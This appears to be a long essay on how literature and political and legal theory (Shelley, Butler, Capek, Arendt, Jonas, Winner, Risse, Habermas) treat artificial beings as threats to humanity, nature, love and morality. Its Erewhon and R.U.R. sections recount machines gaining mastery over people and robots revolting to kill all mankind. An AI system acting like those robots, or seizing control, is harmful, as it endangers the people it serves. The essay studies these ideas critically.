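# Artificial intelligence as a threat to humanity, nature, love and morality in political and legal theory

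## What is said to be at stake, and the stories behind it

For about two centuries, novelists, philosophers and lawyers have argued that people who make artificial life or thinking machines may destroy something they cannot get back. Some fear for the survival of the human species. Others expect people to survive but worry about what kind of life they will have, whether they will still love one another, and whether they will still be able to tell right from wrong and act on it.

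Much of this argument belongs to political theory and legal theory. Political theorists study how people ought to live together, including who may rule, what freedom and equality require, and what citizens owe each other. Legal theorists ask what law is, what it may rightly demand, and what sort of being can obey it or answer for breaking it. Theorists in both fields assume that people have parents and a childhood, make promises, and can take the blame for breaking them. An artificial being that might replace or change people raises a difficulty for both fields even if it never hurts anyone.

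### Four things to lose

The first thing said to be at stake is humanity, a word with two meanings. It can mean a living species, which ends when its last member dies, or a way of being, which includes growing up, working, ageing, and running one's own affairs with other people who are doing the same. An end-of-humanity argument holds that artificial beings could kill off the species or replace what makes it human, but showing one does not show the other. If machines fed, entertained and steered a large and healthy population, the species would survive, but whether a human way of life would survive is a hard question.

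In these debates, "nature" means the living world that people did not design, including their own bodies and births. Someone who values nature for its own sake can object to manufacturing living things even if nobody dies, and might also admit that human extinction would be good for forests.

Love covers the ties between parents and children, partners and friends. Some people fear that artificial companions will replace human ones. A much older fear is that people will create a being whom nobody is willing to love.

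The last thing said to be at stake is morality. According to end-of-morality arguments, people could survive while the conditions for moral judgement, responsibility or equal respect disappear. This would happen if machines took over every decision in which a person could do right or wrong, even if nobody died or was unhappy.

A person can fear for one of humanity, nature, love and morality and think the others safe. A judge, for example, may find extinction far-fetched and still worry about who will answer for a machine's verdict. The legal theorist Roger Brownsword makes a similar distinction in *From Erewhon to AlphaGo* among three things regulators must protect: the conditions for staying alive, such as food, water and a habitable planet; enough trust and predictability for people to make plans; and room for them to develop and act as moral agents. A society could maintain the conditions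 for staying alive and still lose the room for moral agency.

The word "existential", which comes up often in talk about AI, has two senses, and much confusion comes from switching between them. In *Mary Shelley's The Last Man*, the political theorist Eileen Hunt (2022) uses it both for reflection on the meaning of life and death and for a threat to life itself.

In a formal catastrophic-risk argument, stated premises, probabilities or expected losses support the conclusion that AI might cause an irreversible disaster. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a small chance of losing everything can count for more than a large chance of losing a little. The writers whom theorists keep going back to told stories and gave no probabilities, but one of their characters comes close to this reasoning.

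### Frankenstein's unfinished companion

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* (1818) tells of a student from Geneva who makes a living, reasoning creature and abandons it. The creature is made of flesh, and the novel does not mention intelligent machines. Later readers applied the story to AI.

The creature, left to himself, learns language by watching a family in a cottage. They drive him away when he shows himself. He pulls a drowning girl from a river, and her companion shoots him. Outside Geneva he seizes a small boy, hoping that a child so young will not be prejudiced against his looks and might grow up as his friend. The boy screams that his father is M. Frankenstein, and the creature strangles him. Then the creature finds his maker, Victor, and demands a female of his own kind.

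Victor refuses, because the two together might devastate the world. The creature promises that he and his mate will go to the wilds of South America, live on acorns and berries, and never come near people again. Victor gives in, because he feels that a maker owes his creature some happiness and because he fears what the creature can do. Later, alone in the Orkney Islands with the second body well advanced, he reconsiders, this time reasoning as follows.

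1. He does not know what she will be like. He did not know with the first creature either, and she might turn out ten thousand times worse.
2. She has promised nothing. Her mate swore to keep away from people, but she will have a mind of her own and may refuse to honour a bargain that others struck before she existed.
3. The two may hate each other. He loathes his own ugliness and could loathe it more in her. She could prefer human beauty and leave him, and then he would be alone again with a fresh grievance.
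4. Even if they do settle in the Americas, they will want children, and their descendants could make the existence of the human species "precarious and full of terror".
5. He has no right to lay that danger on every later generation in order to buy his own peace.

The fourth step is the most important because it holds even if the first three fears prove groundless. It concerns only the species. Although the work disgusts Victor, he never objects in this list that a second creature would be unnatural. On his deathbed he says that he did owe the creature happiness, but that his duties to his fellow humans came first "because they included a greater proportion of happiness or misery". This is very nearly an expected-loss argument, though without numbers.

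Victor's argument has gaps. He never asks whether he could make a companion who cannot bear children, which would remove the argument's fourth step. He also gives little thought to the consequences of refusing, and the creature goes on to kill his closest friend and then, on the wedding night, his bride. He decides in a rage, tearing the half-made body to pieces when he looks up and sees the creature grinning at the window. Afterwards, by his own account, he shuts out any thought that might lead him to a different conclusion, which is a reason to distrust him even if one accepts his argument.

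The creature says in his own defence, "I am malicious because I am miserable". He blames his vices on a solitude that other people forced on him, and says the company of an equal would bring out his virtues. His best evidence is that he was kind until he was shot for rescuing a girl from a river. If he is right, the first step in Victor's argument is mistaken, because it treats the second creature's character as a matter of luck when Victor and his neighbours would have a large part in forming it. Her children's character would also depend on how people treated them, so they need not become a "race of devils".

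But the creature most needs to prove that he would now be harmless, and he cannot. Nobody has treated him kindly since he began to kill, and Victor has only the creature's oath to go on. Over Victor's corpse, the creature admits to a "frightful selfishness" and says that he chose evil willingly. In the same speech he asks why he should count as the only criminal when all humankind had sinned against him, and Shelley does not settle whether he or Victor is right.

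In *Frankenstein*, then, the danger to the human species exists only in Victor's prediction. The harm that actually occurs is the loss of love, since the creature never receives any and causes the deaths of nearly everyone Victor loves. Hunt therefore reads the book as more about people failing to care for one another than about technology.

Eight years later, Shelley did imagine the near-extinction of humanity, though from a plague rather than an artificial being. In *The Last Man* (1826), set late in the twenty-first century, the plague breaks out on the battlefields of a very long war between Greece and Turkey. Trade, travel and more war spread it around the world, until a man named Verney is left alone in the ruins of Rome, the last human alive as far as he knows. He has survived but has no one to share his life with, so both of Hunt's senses of "existential" apply to him.

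### Erewhon and the machines that people serve

Machines enter the story with Samuel Butler's 1872 satire *Erewhon*. A traveller crosses a mountain range into a country that punishes people for falling ill and sympathises with those who commit crimes. The country has almost no machinery, and the officials who search him are alarmed by his watch. The Erewhonians once had engines better than anything in Victorian England, but they destroyed them after a scholar wrote a treatise against them.

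Butler had tried out the scholar's argument years earlier in "Darwin among the Machines", a newspaper article he wrote in a remote district of New Zealand and published in Christchurch in June 1863. He applied the theory of evolution in Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then less than four years old, to machines.

The scholar begins by noting that the earth once held no conscious thing. Consciousness later arose from matter that had none, so its absence from present machines is little evidence about future ones. He adds that machines have changed more in a few centuries than animals and plants have in ages. He answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce by saying that they already make other machines. They need human help, but red clover needs the bumble bee and is still considered able to reproduce.

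The next part of the argument is that people scrap poor machines and improve good ones, and whoever uses the best machines does better than whoever refuses them. Profit therefore selects machines much as the struggle for existence selects animals, and no machine has to want anything for this to happen. Meanwhile, people come to depend on the machines. Many already spend their whole lives stoking and tending engines, and if every machine vanished overnight, most of the population would starve. Machines turn from servants into masters so gradually that at no point would anyone think of rebelling.

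The scholar concedes that the new masters might keep people in comfort, as farmers keep useful animals, but he still finds the prospect horrible. His argument is therefore about the end of humanity only in the second sense, in which the species survives but no longer runs its own affairs.

Dependence may not be the same as subjection, since people would starve without wheat and nobody supposes that wheat governs them. Butler has a second Erewhonian writer reply along these lines, arguing that machines are extra limbs carried outside the body, so that a man with a spade simply has a longer forearm. Butler based these pages on another newspaper article, in which he had looked at machines from a different point of view, and he later built a theory on it that he thought quite sound. The scholar's alarm therefore can't safely be taken for Butler's own. A better test of subjection may be whether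 the machine is made to fit the person, as a spade is, or the person has to adapt to the machine, as factory workers do when they get up at the whistle.

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, a scholar persuades the Erewhonians to destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, after years of wrangling over whether to spare a type of mangle used by washerwomen. Brownsword uses the story to ask how far regulators should go with machines that learn. He wants some precaution but would not destroy the machines.

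### The robots of R.U.R.

Unlike Butler's machines, the robots in Karel Capek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* rebel. Capek wrote the play in Czech in 1920, and Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair made the English version of 1923. It introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Its robots are artificial people, not metal machines, and their makers mix them in vats from a substance that behaves like living matter. An engineer has left out everything that does not help with work, so they have excellent memories but no feelings, and would go to their own dissection without complaint.

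Harry Domin, who runs the factory, has a generous aim. He says that within ten years robots will produce so much that goods will have practically no price. Poverty will end, and people, freed from the degradation of labour, will live only to perfect themselves. Alquist, the company's builder, is uneasy and says, "There was some kind of virtue in toil and weariness." Domin answers that people who set out to transform the world cannot reckon with what is lost.

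Ten years later, workers in America have revolted against the robots and smashed them, and people have given the robots guns to put down the revolt. Governments have bought robots as soldiers, and wars have followed. Women have stopped having children, and a newspaper reports another week without a recorded birth. Dr Gall, the factory's physiologist, cannot explain it. He says only that people have become superfluous, and that one might almost think nature had taken offence.

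Capek then shows why nobody stops making robots. The universities petition for limits on production and warn of extinction, but the shareholders refuse. Governments want more robots to strengthen their armies, and manufacturers keep ordering them. When Domin's wife, Helena, asks whether anyone has demanded a complete halt, Gall replies that no one has the courage, because people find it more convenient to have robots do the work and would stone to death anyone who did.

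The robots then revolt, led by some of the few hundred that Gall has secretly made more like human beings at Helena's wish. In their manifesto they call man a parasite and order robots everywhere to kill all mankind, spare the factories and railways, and go back to work. Robots outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. Domin had planned to build robots of different nations that would hate one another, but he never gets the chance. Helena has burned the only instructions for making robots, and even the best of them last about twenty years, so the victorious robots are dying out too.

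In this play, humanity would have died out even without the revolt, which gets most of the attention, because births had already stopped. If Gall had not altered the robots, extinction would have come more slowly, and nobody in particular would have been to blame. The characters disagree about the cause. Gall blames his own experiment, while Alquist blames everyone, himself included, for putting profit and progress first. Even with the robots at the garden railing, Domin does not regret having tried to end the servitude of labour.

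In *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the robots spare Alquist because he works with his hands, and he is soon the last man on earth. In the closing scene, he finds that two of the humanised robots, Primus and a second Helena, have fallen in love. He blesses them, renames them Adam and Eve and sends them out into the world. The summary at the front of the English edition calls this a fresh start for mankind and a victory for nature.

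That is true on one meaning of "humanity" and false on the other. Only one human being is left alive, and he is old. If humanity is a species, the play ends in total loss, whatever the robots feel for each other. But something human has passed to the robots if humanity is a way of being centred on love. *Erewhon* reverses this, because its scholar expects the species to survive but lose its independence. Readers who find one of these endings much worse than the other learn which kind of humanity they care about.

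| Story | Humanity | Nature | Love | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein* | The species, but only in Victor's forecast | Absent from Victor's reasons for stopping | The creature gets none and kills those whom Victor loves | Maker and creature both argue from duty |
| *The Last Man* | The species, through war and plague | Outlives nearly everyone | Verney loses all company | War and betrayal help the plague along |
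| *Erewhon* | The way of being, while the species survives | Machines evolve faster than animals and plants | Not at issue | People lose control of their own affairs |
| *R.U.R.* | The species dies, and the way of being may pass to robots | Births stop without explanation | Returns in two robots | Alquist fears for the virtue in toil |

A threat to morality is harder to find in these stories than a threat to humanity, nature or love. Victor and his creature argue about obligation to the end, and the Erewhonians quarrel publicly and at length over what they ought to destroy. None of the stories describes people who live safely among obliging machines and no longer have any occasion to do right. Domin's promised world, in which nobody needs to serve anybody, comes closest, but the robots revolt before anyone can find out how living there would affect people.

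## Arendt, Jonas and Winner on technology and the human condition, 1958 to 1979

By the 1950s, the world without toil that Domin promises in *R.U.R.* had become a common forecast. In *The Human Condition*, Hannah Arendt (1958), a German-born political theorist who had settled in the United States, expected automation to empty the factories within a few decades. She was troubled by how eager people seemed to escape the circumstances under which human beings had always lived, not by the prospect of a robot revolt. These circumstances, which she called the human condition, include birth and death, the earth, and life among other people, no two of whom are the same.

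Arendt's prologue opens with the first artificial satellite, launched in 1957. She noticed that people greeted it with more relief than pride, as a first "step toward escape from men's imprisonment to the earth". She thought nobody had ever before described the earth as a prison for the body, though philosophers had long described the body as a prison for the soul. She suspected the same wish to escape in scientists who hoped to create life in a test tube, breed superior people from frozen germ cells, or extend the human lifespan far past a hundred years. In her view, they all wanted to exchange an existence that nobody had made for one they had made themselves.

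Arendt did not doubt that people could exchange human existence as it had been given to them for something they had made themselves, just as they could already destroy all life on earth. She asked whether they wanted to, which no experiment can answer. She therefore called it "a political question of the first order" and refused to leave it to professional scientists or professional politicians.

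Arendt had another reason for keeping decisions about technology from the scientists. She thought that politics consists of people talking and making sense to one another, and that modern physicists state truths in mathematics that nobody can translate back into speech. In *The Conquest of Space and the Stature of Man*, an essay reprinted in 2007, she adds that the scientist has had to give up common sense along with normal language. This proves less than she wants, because citizens can argue about whether to build a bomb without following the equations behind it. Her point about wishes is stronger. An expert can tell people what a technology will do, but this knowledge gives him no special say in whether they should want it.

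Automation worried Arendt for a different reason from Alquist's. Alquist sees virtue in toil, while Arendt ranked labour, the endless effort of keeping bodies alive, below work and action. Work produces lasting things, such as tables and buildings. Action is what people start among themselves by word and deed, and politics consists of it. She complained that modern people had come to regard everything as labour, so that even presidents and kings thought of their offices as jobs. Machines would free people from labour after they had forgotten what else there was to do. Her timing was wrong, since factories still employ people nearly seventy years later, but her argument concerns the state people will be in when labour does run out.

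### Natality, and the objection that the human condition has always changed

The book centres on natality, Arendt's word for the fact that each human being enters the world by birth as someone new. Each person can therefore begin something that nobody could have predicted from what went before. Arendt compares such beginnings to the origin of life from dead matter, which was also extremely improbable. She thought that natality, more than mortality, might be the central idea of political thought, since politics depends on people starting things. She mentions robots only as a contrast. If people acted without speaking, she says, there would be only "performing robots", whose deeds nobody could understand because nobody would be there to say who had done them and why.

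Arendt accepts much of the objection that the human condition has always changed, through farming, writing and the steam engine, while people remained people. She says that whatever people make or touch immediately becomes a condition of their lives. She also denies that the human condition is the same as human nature, and doubts that anyone could know what human nature is. She writes that even emigrants to another planet "would still be human", though they would live under conditions almost entirely of their own making.

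Arendt thinks people cannot permanently lose certain capacities as long as the human condition stays as it is. She doesn't argue that technology will turn people into something inhuman, and her position doesn't allow her to. The plough and the steam engine did not remove birth, death or the company of others. But for the emigrants to another planet in her example, labour, work, action and thought as we know it would no longer make sense.

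That last claim looks too strong. Colonists on Mars would have to grow food and build shelters, and they would surely disagree about who should govern. Arendt also gives no way to tell a change that only adds a new condition from one that removes an old one. But the objection has a gap too, because none of the earlier changes that people came through affected how humans come to exist. Those changes are therefore little evidence about one that does.

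Arendt argues that humanity could be replaced even while the species survives. In the closing pages of *The Human Condition*, she imagines a society of jobholders who need only function automatically, and she thinks the modern age may end in "the deadliest, most sterile passivity history has ever known".

### What calculating machines leave out

Butler's scholar feared that people would become servants of their machines. Arendt finds the usual debate about this sterile, because people adjusted themselves to machines the moment they designed them. She agrees that the hand guides a tool while a machine forces the worker's body into its own rhythm, but she cares more about how machines change the things they produce. Manufacturers had once designed machines to make the products they wanted, but had begun to design products around what machines could easily make. She thinks a world furnished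 this way might supply everyone's needs without limit and still fail as a home, because nothing in it would last.

She also writes directly about computers, and here her argument depends on separating three mental activities that people tend to run together:

- Thought has no aim outside itself and produces no results. She considers it the source of philosophy and of works of art.
- Cognition pursues a definite aim, as a scientist does, and stops when it gets there.
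- Logical reasoning draws conclusions from rules or premises. It is a kind of brain power, and intelligence tests measure it much as a scale measures strength.

Arendt says electronic machines beat people at logical reasoning because they are faster. She argues that they would be little artificial men only if humans were merely animals with unusually strong brains. In her view, if a machine can reckon with consequences, then Thomas Hobbes and the modern thinkers who followed him were wrong to consider reckoning the highest human capacity.

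Better computers cannot refute Arendt's view, since she grants their superiority from the start. This is also a weakness. If thought leaves no results, no performance could ever show whether a machine thinks. Poetry is a harder case for her, because she held that a poem is closer to thought than any other work of art. Computer programs now write verse that many readers accept as a person's. Either these programs think, or people can no longer take a poem as a sign that somebody thought. Arendt could accept the second answer, but she would lose the best outward evidence of thinking that she had.

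Günther Anders, a philosopher and Arendt's former husband, described a related feeling that he called Promethean shame. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (roughly "the obsolescence of man", 1956), he argued that people who compare themselves with their own flawless products feel ashamed of having been born rather than manufactured. On this view, the wish to remake human beings comes from embarrassment as much as from ambition. Arendt cites the book for a different point, that nuclear tests are no longer experiments, because an experiment needs a closed-off space and the effects of the bombs are so large that the laboratory takes in the whole globe.

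### Jonas's two duties

Hans Jonas, another German-born philosopher, asked what people owe to others when technological experiments can affect the whole planet. He outlined his answer in a talk, *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), and gave the full theory in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. The book covers nuclear war, ecological damage and genetic engineering. Later readers extended his argument to intelligent machines.

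Jonas begins with a chorus in Sophocles's *Antigone* that marvels at human cleverness but calls the earth deathless and unwearied, though men plough it year after year. As long as that was true, Jonas says, moral rules only had to cover neighbours and contemporaries, and nobody blamed a person for the remote effects of a well-meant act. He argues that modern technology has ended this, because its effects spread over the planet and are often irreversible. They also accumulate, so each generation acts in a situation that no earlier one had to face, and people's power to act has outgrown their ability to predict the results.

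Jonas concludes that people need a new imperative, which he words in several ways. The plainest is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." Another requires the effects of action to be compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He addresses governments more than individuals because private choices rarely have effects on this scale.

Jonas recognised that Immanuel Kant's ethics could not establish a duty to ensure that humanity continues. Kant's test of an action is whether everyone could adopt its principle without contradiction, but we can imagine without contradiction that humanity ends, or that people now alive live well in ways that harm later generations. Jonas thought only metaphysics could ground the duty.

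The word "genuine" adds a second duty. Jonas says that there ought always to be a world fit for people to live in, and that a humanity "worthy of the human name" ought to live in it. A government could ensure that people continue to exist without ensuring that they remain human. Most readers took up the first duty. Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas’ Ethik der Verantwortung*, notes that the book drew attention mainly for its idea of responsibility for the existence of future generations, and therefore for preserving nature.

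In the talk, Jonas illustrates failure in the second duty with schools that give children drugs to make them want to learn and doctors who calm aggressive people by stimulating their brains. He objects to managing healthy people this way, though not to relieving a patient's suffering, because whoever bypasses a person's own reasons moves a step "from responsible subjects to programmed behavior systems". This is already an argument that technology could end morality, and it works even if everyone involved is content. He also borrows Arendt's concept of natality to question very long lives. If nobody died, nobody could have children, and the world would lose the people who see it for the first time.

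The two duties seem to conflict. Jonas says that humanity ought to go on even if unhappiness always outweighs happiness, and even if immorality outweighs morality, yet he also insists that people be worthy of the name. Perhaps his remark that the duty secures the existence of "mere candidates for a moral order" resolves the conflict. Wicked people are still candidates because they could have done better, but people whom others have programmed are not. On this reading, the second duty is fairly modest, since it forbids destroying the ability to choose but does not demand that anyone choose well.

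A harder conflict remains, because survival might one day require altering people, say to withstand a ruined climate. The duty that there be people would then recommend what the duty that they remain human might forbid. Nor can Jonas simply appeal to an agreed picture of humanity. In the talk he admits that he gets stuck here, since modern science has stripped nature, and then man, of any value from which to derive a norm. (Jürgen Habermas later took up his worry about genetic engineering and looked for a less metaphysical basis.)

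### Ruling by fear

Jonas addresses the missing picture with what he calls the heuristics of fear, a heuristic being a method of finding things out. *Hans Jonas Textblatt 2* (Gabriel 2018) reprints a passage in which Jonas says that people learn what is at stake only when they know that it is at stake. Someone who can't define a human being may still recoil from a forecast of what human beings could become, and the recoil shows what that person wants to protect. In the same passage, Jonas applies this to the integrity of what people are as well as to their physical survival.

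Fear is an imperfect guide because people recoil from all sorts of things, as the cottagers in *Frankenstein* did from a creature who had done them only kindness. It can direct people's attention, but they still have to work out whether what they fear losing is valuable or only familiar.

Jonas then adds the rule that a bad forecast should take priority over a good one. Predictions about the distant effects of technology are uncertain, and anyone who wants to go ahead can use that uncertainty as an excuse. Jonas treats it as grounds for caution, and in the 1972 talk he had already called ignorance of the final consequences a reason for restraint. His argument rests largely on his observation that the effects are cumulative and hard to reverse. People who hold back because of a bad forecast that proves false lose some benefits but can usually try again, while going ahead on a good forecast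 that proves false may cause irreversible harm.

The theory is strictest about gambling. People constantly stake their own goods, and often other people's, but Jonas rules out any gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole", as quoted in *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books. Victor Frankenstein reasons similarly when he decides he has no right to endanger every later generation for his own peace. The rule is related to maximin, the policy of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Some also see it as the source of the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to restrict an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. Bertrand (2019) cites Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, who credits Jonas with formulating that principle.

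Taken literally, a rule that the worst forecast should decide policy can forbid everything. Suppose a government considers stopping a line of research on viruses because somebody has described how it could end in an engineered plague that kills everyone. Somebody else can describe a natural plague that kills everyone because the research stopped, so the rule forbids both the research and the ban on it.

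Jonas can answer part of this. His no-gambling rule covers only threats to humanity as a whole, which excludes most ordinary risks. He also considers it a prime duty to learn as much as possible about consequences, so an unsupported story of doom should not count as a forecast. But once his defenders ask how well supported each forecast is, they have begun to weigh probabilities, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. The rule works best when one option threatens everything and the other only brings a limited loss, but it gives little help when both could end in disaster.

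He was also less confident than Arendt about who should decide. Elected governments answer to people now alive, and "the unborn are powerless". Arendt would leave such questions to the agreement of many citizens, but those citizens are all alive now, and the talk doesn't propose a way to give future people a vote.

### Winner's technology out of control

Jonas writes as though people could control technology if they accepted the duty to do so. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner traced the idea that technology is out of control through modern political thought. He also tried to say what could be true in that idea if machines have no will of their own.

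Part of his answer is a process he called reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they already have. Suppose a company builds a large power station because a town needs electricity. The station pays for itself only when it runs close to capacity, so the managers advertise electric heating and lobby for rules that guarantee sales. After twenty years the town council treats rising consumption as a measure of progress and a proposal to use less as a plan for decline. People now create demand to keep the station running. Everyone involved had sensible reasons, and nobody decided that the town should want more electricity for its own sake.

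Butler's scholar had explained the growth of machines by competition, since people who used the best machines did better. Winner's process goes further because it changes what people count as doing better. This change isn't always bad. People bought telephones to send urgent messages and found that they enjoyed talking to their friends, and few of them would call that a loss of control. Perhaps the sign of trouble is that people can no longer give up the means even when they dislike how it has changed their aims.

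Winner holds that people can be responsible for a result even if nobody chose it, and he uses *Frankenstein* to explain why. He returned to the novel forty years later in an essay also called *Frankenstein*, which Resilience published in 2017. In his view, Victor's great failure is that he walks away from what he has made. The creature tells him, "Do your duty towards me". Winner takes this to mean that anyone who invents something powerful must also find it a place among people. The desire for power comes first, and the sense of obligation comes late or not at all. His modern example is the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who said some months after Hiroshima that the bomb was by ordinary standards "an evil thing", and in the same speech defended knowledge as a good in itself.

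In the essay, Winner is scathing about the scientists and businessmen who had begun to warn that AI could end the human race. He remarks that hardly any of them wanted to stop, which was true enough in 2017, and that they did not think to invite into the debate the workers whose jobs were about to disappear. He mocks an open letter calling for research on "robust and beneficial" AI as the kind of thing Victor might have sent to his colleagues. This seems unfair, because Victor did no research into how his creature would behave or what it would need, and scientists who study this beforehand are at least trying to avoid his mistake. Winner's complaint about who takes part in the discussion is much harder to answer.

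His reading also fits the first creature better than the second. Decent treatment might well have prevented the murders, but no amount of care from her maker could guarantee that the companion would keep the bargain her mate had made, so a responsible maker might sometimes have to decide not to make the thing.

### Risse on Heidegger and machines with rights

Arendt, Anders and Jonas had all studied under the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Mathias Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, applies two of Heidegger's ideas to intelligent machines in *Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence and Heideggerian Technoskepticism* (2019). He acknowledges Heidegger's involvement with the Nazis.

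Heidegger argues that technology is more than a set of tools, because it shapes what people notice and how they value it. His example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. The people who run it see the river as a supply of water power, while an old wooden bridge let those who crossed it see the river as something to respect. The danger is that people come to treat everything, including one another, as a stock of resources, and then forget that they ever saw things differently. Risse wants people to keep using technology, but in ways that enrich human life, and to keep caring about things for their own sake.

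Risse offers the other idea as reassurance. Heidegger held that human beings understand the world by living in it with a body, among other people, and caring about things. A machine does not become more human by growing more intelligent, so Risse concludes that people will be harder to replace than they would be if intelligence were all that mattered.

His account of the coming decades makes this somewhat less reassuring. In what he calls the medium term, technology has transformed society, but nobody yet has reason to give machines moral consideration for their own sake. He fears that the owners of data and algorithms will then no longer need most other people as workers or customers, whereas landowners once needed tenants and factory owners needed both workers and customers. Rich people who need nobody could withdraw behind walls and let machines look after them. This could happen even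 if machines did not resemble human beings, since a machine can make a worker superfluous without caring about anything.

Risse thinks this would threaten justice. People can now demand a fair share because they contribute to a common economy and obey its rules. If most of them stop contributing, he argues, they lose that basis for their claim. They could still appeal to their common humanity, but he expects this to move few of those who hold the wealth, and he fears that nobody will feel obliged to let them share. His fear differs from Arendt's, which was that people without labour would not know how to live. He therefore wants the human rights movement to press for a fairer distribution of wealth within and between countries now, before the ties that support such demands disappear.

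In the long term, machines may have a claim to moral consideration. Risse tests this against the main theories of mind. If people have souls, it is hard to say why a sufficiently sophisticated machine could not have one. If mental properties emerge when matter is organised in the right way, silicon might serve as well as carbon. And if a mental state is defined by the role it plays, as functionalists hold, then machines could have minds in a fairly straightforward sense. He finds no theory that rules machines out, though this does not show that any machine will have a mind. He concludes only that some machines will quite plausibly have some moral status, which may or may not fall short of a human being's. He even suggests a universal declaration of rights for all full ethical agents, whatever they are made of.

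Arendt and Jonas asked what people would lose by remaking the conditions of human life, whereas Risse asks whom else people might have to live with. He believes a society that treats its human members justly will more easily make room for machines. He offers little argument for this link, and it may not hold. People who have just won a fair share might be the least willing to divide it again with machines, which never sleep and can be copied.

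## Habermas on why morality may depend on human nature, 2001

Jonas wanted people to remain human, but could not say what that meant without metaphysics. Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher and social theorist known for his work on public debate and democracy, shared Jonas's worry about genetic engineering and tried to state it in terms that citizens of any religion or none could accept. In *The Future of Human Nature*, published in German in 2001, Habermas (2003) argues that parents who design their children might damage morality itself, even if the children are healthy and nobody has broken a moral rule.

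In 2001, German politicians were debating whether to allow research on embryos and genetic screening before implantation. Habermas was concerned with what might come later, a "liberal eugenics" in which parents choose their children's traits on a market, much as they choose schools, while the state stays neutral. Humanity would survive this, perhaps in better health than before, so his argument is about the end of morality rather than human extinction. Francis Fukuyama and Michael Sandel also opposed genetic enhancement, for different reasons.

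### The argument in steps

Habermas distinguishes *moral* from *ethical* questions, though most people use the two words interchangeably. A moral question, such as whether the police may torture a suspect, concerns how to live together justly, and people who reason about it can hope for an answer in everyone's equal interest. An ethical question concerns who a person or group is and wants to be. Whether a country should use nuclear power is partly an ethical question, because the answer depends on how its people rank health and security against prosperity, and other countries may rank them differently.

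Habermas thinks philosophers can no longer tell people how to live, because citizens disagree about God and the good life and no argument will settle the disagreement. He has long argued that philosophers should stick to questions of justice, but in this book he makes an exception.

1. Morality exists between people. Dignity is not something a person has by nature, "like intelligence or blue eyes". It consists in the respect that members of a moral community owe one another. An embryo is not yet a member, although people still may not do whatever they like with it.
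2. To take part in such a community, a person has to see herself in a certain way. She must think that she leads her own life and can answer for it, and that she is by birth the equal of everyone else.
3. This view of oneself belongs to a shared understanding of what it is to be human, which Habermas calls species ethics. Religions and philosophies word it differently, but he thinks the great ones overlap enough to support a morality of equal respect.
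4. Part of that understanding is the difference between what has grown and what somebody has made. Carpenters make tables out of passive wood. Farmers and doctors have to go along with a living thing that regulates itself. Until now, nobody has had to answer for a child's genes, because chance combined them.
5. Parents who alter genes to get the traits they like approach the beginning of a person as a maker approaches material, and the difference between the grown and the made begins to blur.
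6. Their child may then be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life, because somebody else had a hand in it before she was born.
7. She may also be unable to see herself as her makers' equal, because she can never do to them what they did to her.
8. If designing children became normal, people could lose the self-understanding they need in order to take part in morality. Yet the parents violate nobody's rights, since at the moment they choose there is no person who has any. The objection therefore has to come from species ethics.

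Habermas writes "may" and "might" almost everywhere. He says that he has no conclusive moral argument, only a reason for caution and moderation. He thinks reason can justify the rules of morality without species ethics, but that people depend on species ethics to see themselves, and to want to see themselves, as the sort of beings to whom those rules apply.

Habermas draws on Arendt's idea of natality. He suggests that a person can think of herself as starting something new partly because her own beginning was not another person's project. He admits that this doesn't strictly follow from what Arendt wrote.

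Habermas does not object to genetic engineering as such. A doctor who corrects a gene for a terrible disease can reasonably assume that the future person would agree, and so treats the embryo as someone who will one day be able to say yes or no. A designer who adds a talent for music can't assume that agreement. Habermas knows that the border between healing and improving is blurred, and he expects citizens to keep arguing about where it lies.

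### The designed child and the drilled child

Suppose two girls grow up to be violinists. Clara's parents chose genes they hoped would give her perfect pitch and quick fingers. Vera's parents left her genes alone but made her practise four hours a day from the age of four. At twenty, both would rather be vets and are furious with their parents.

Habermas thinks that only Vera can contest what her parents wanted for her. They tried to shape her by praising, scolding, bribing and explaining. She was too young to judge their reasons, but they were talking to her, and a child can in principle reject what she is told. Later she can reconsider her upbringing, work out why her father needed a soloist in the family, and conclude that the ambition was his. Habermas, who has psychoanalysis in mind, believes that this kind of insight can overcome even neurotic habits.

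Clara's parents never addressed their decision to her, though she can shout at them just as loudly and they can explain themselves just as well. They acted on a cell, according to their own wishes, and understanding them will not undo what they did. Habermas calls the genetic program "a mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact", which leaves her with a choice between fatalism and resentment.

Habermas thinks Clara may be troubled by knowing that somebody meant her to be the way she is. He does not think she is bound to be unhappy, and he does not assume that her genes will force her to play the violin. If she loves the violin and makes her parents' hopes her own, it makes no fundamental difference to him whether those hopes reached her through her genes or her upbringing.

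One objection is that people whose genes nobody chose also have talents they don't want, and nobody thinks less of a gifted mathematician who becomes a footballer. Habermas replies that nobody is to blame for talents that arise by chance, whereas Clara can demand to know why her parents chose a talent for music rather than for working with animals. Once the technique exists, children whose genes were left alone can make the same complaint, because their parents also made a decision.

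Vera's position also differs from Clara's on equality. Children outgrow their dependence on their parents and may end up making decisions for them. Clara will grow up too, but she can never design the people who designed her. Habermas holds that among equals no dependence on another person may be irreversible. He concedes that every child depends irreversibly on her parents for her existence, but says this settles only that she exists, not what she will be like.

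The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy could not see why any of this should affect Clara's moral standing. She can vote, make promises and take the blame like anybody else, wherever her genes came from. Habermas agrees that other people would probably treat her as an equal, as they do people conceived through IVF, but he fears that she will think less of herself. This reply saves the argument but makes it partly a claim about psychology. Eileen Hunt later objected to Habermas on behalf of the made children.

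### What he says about robots

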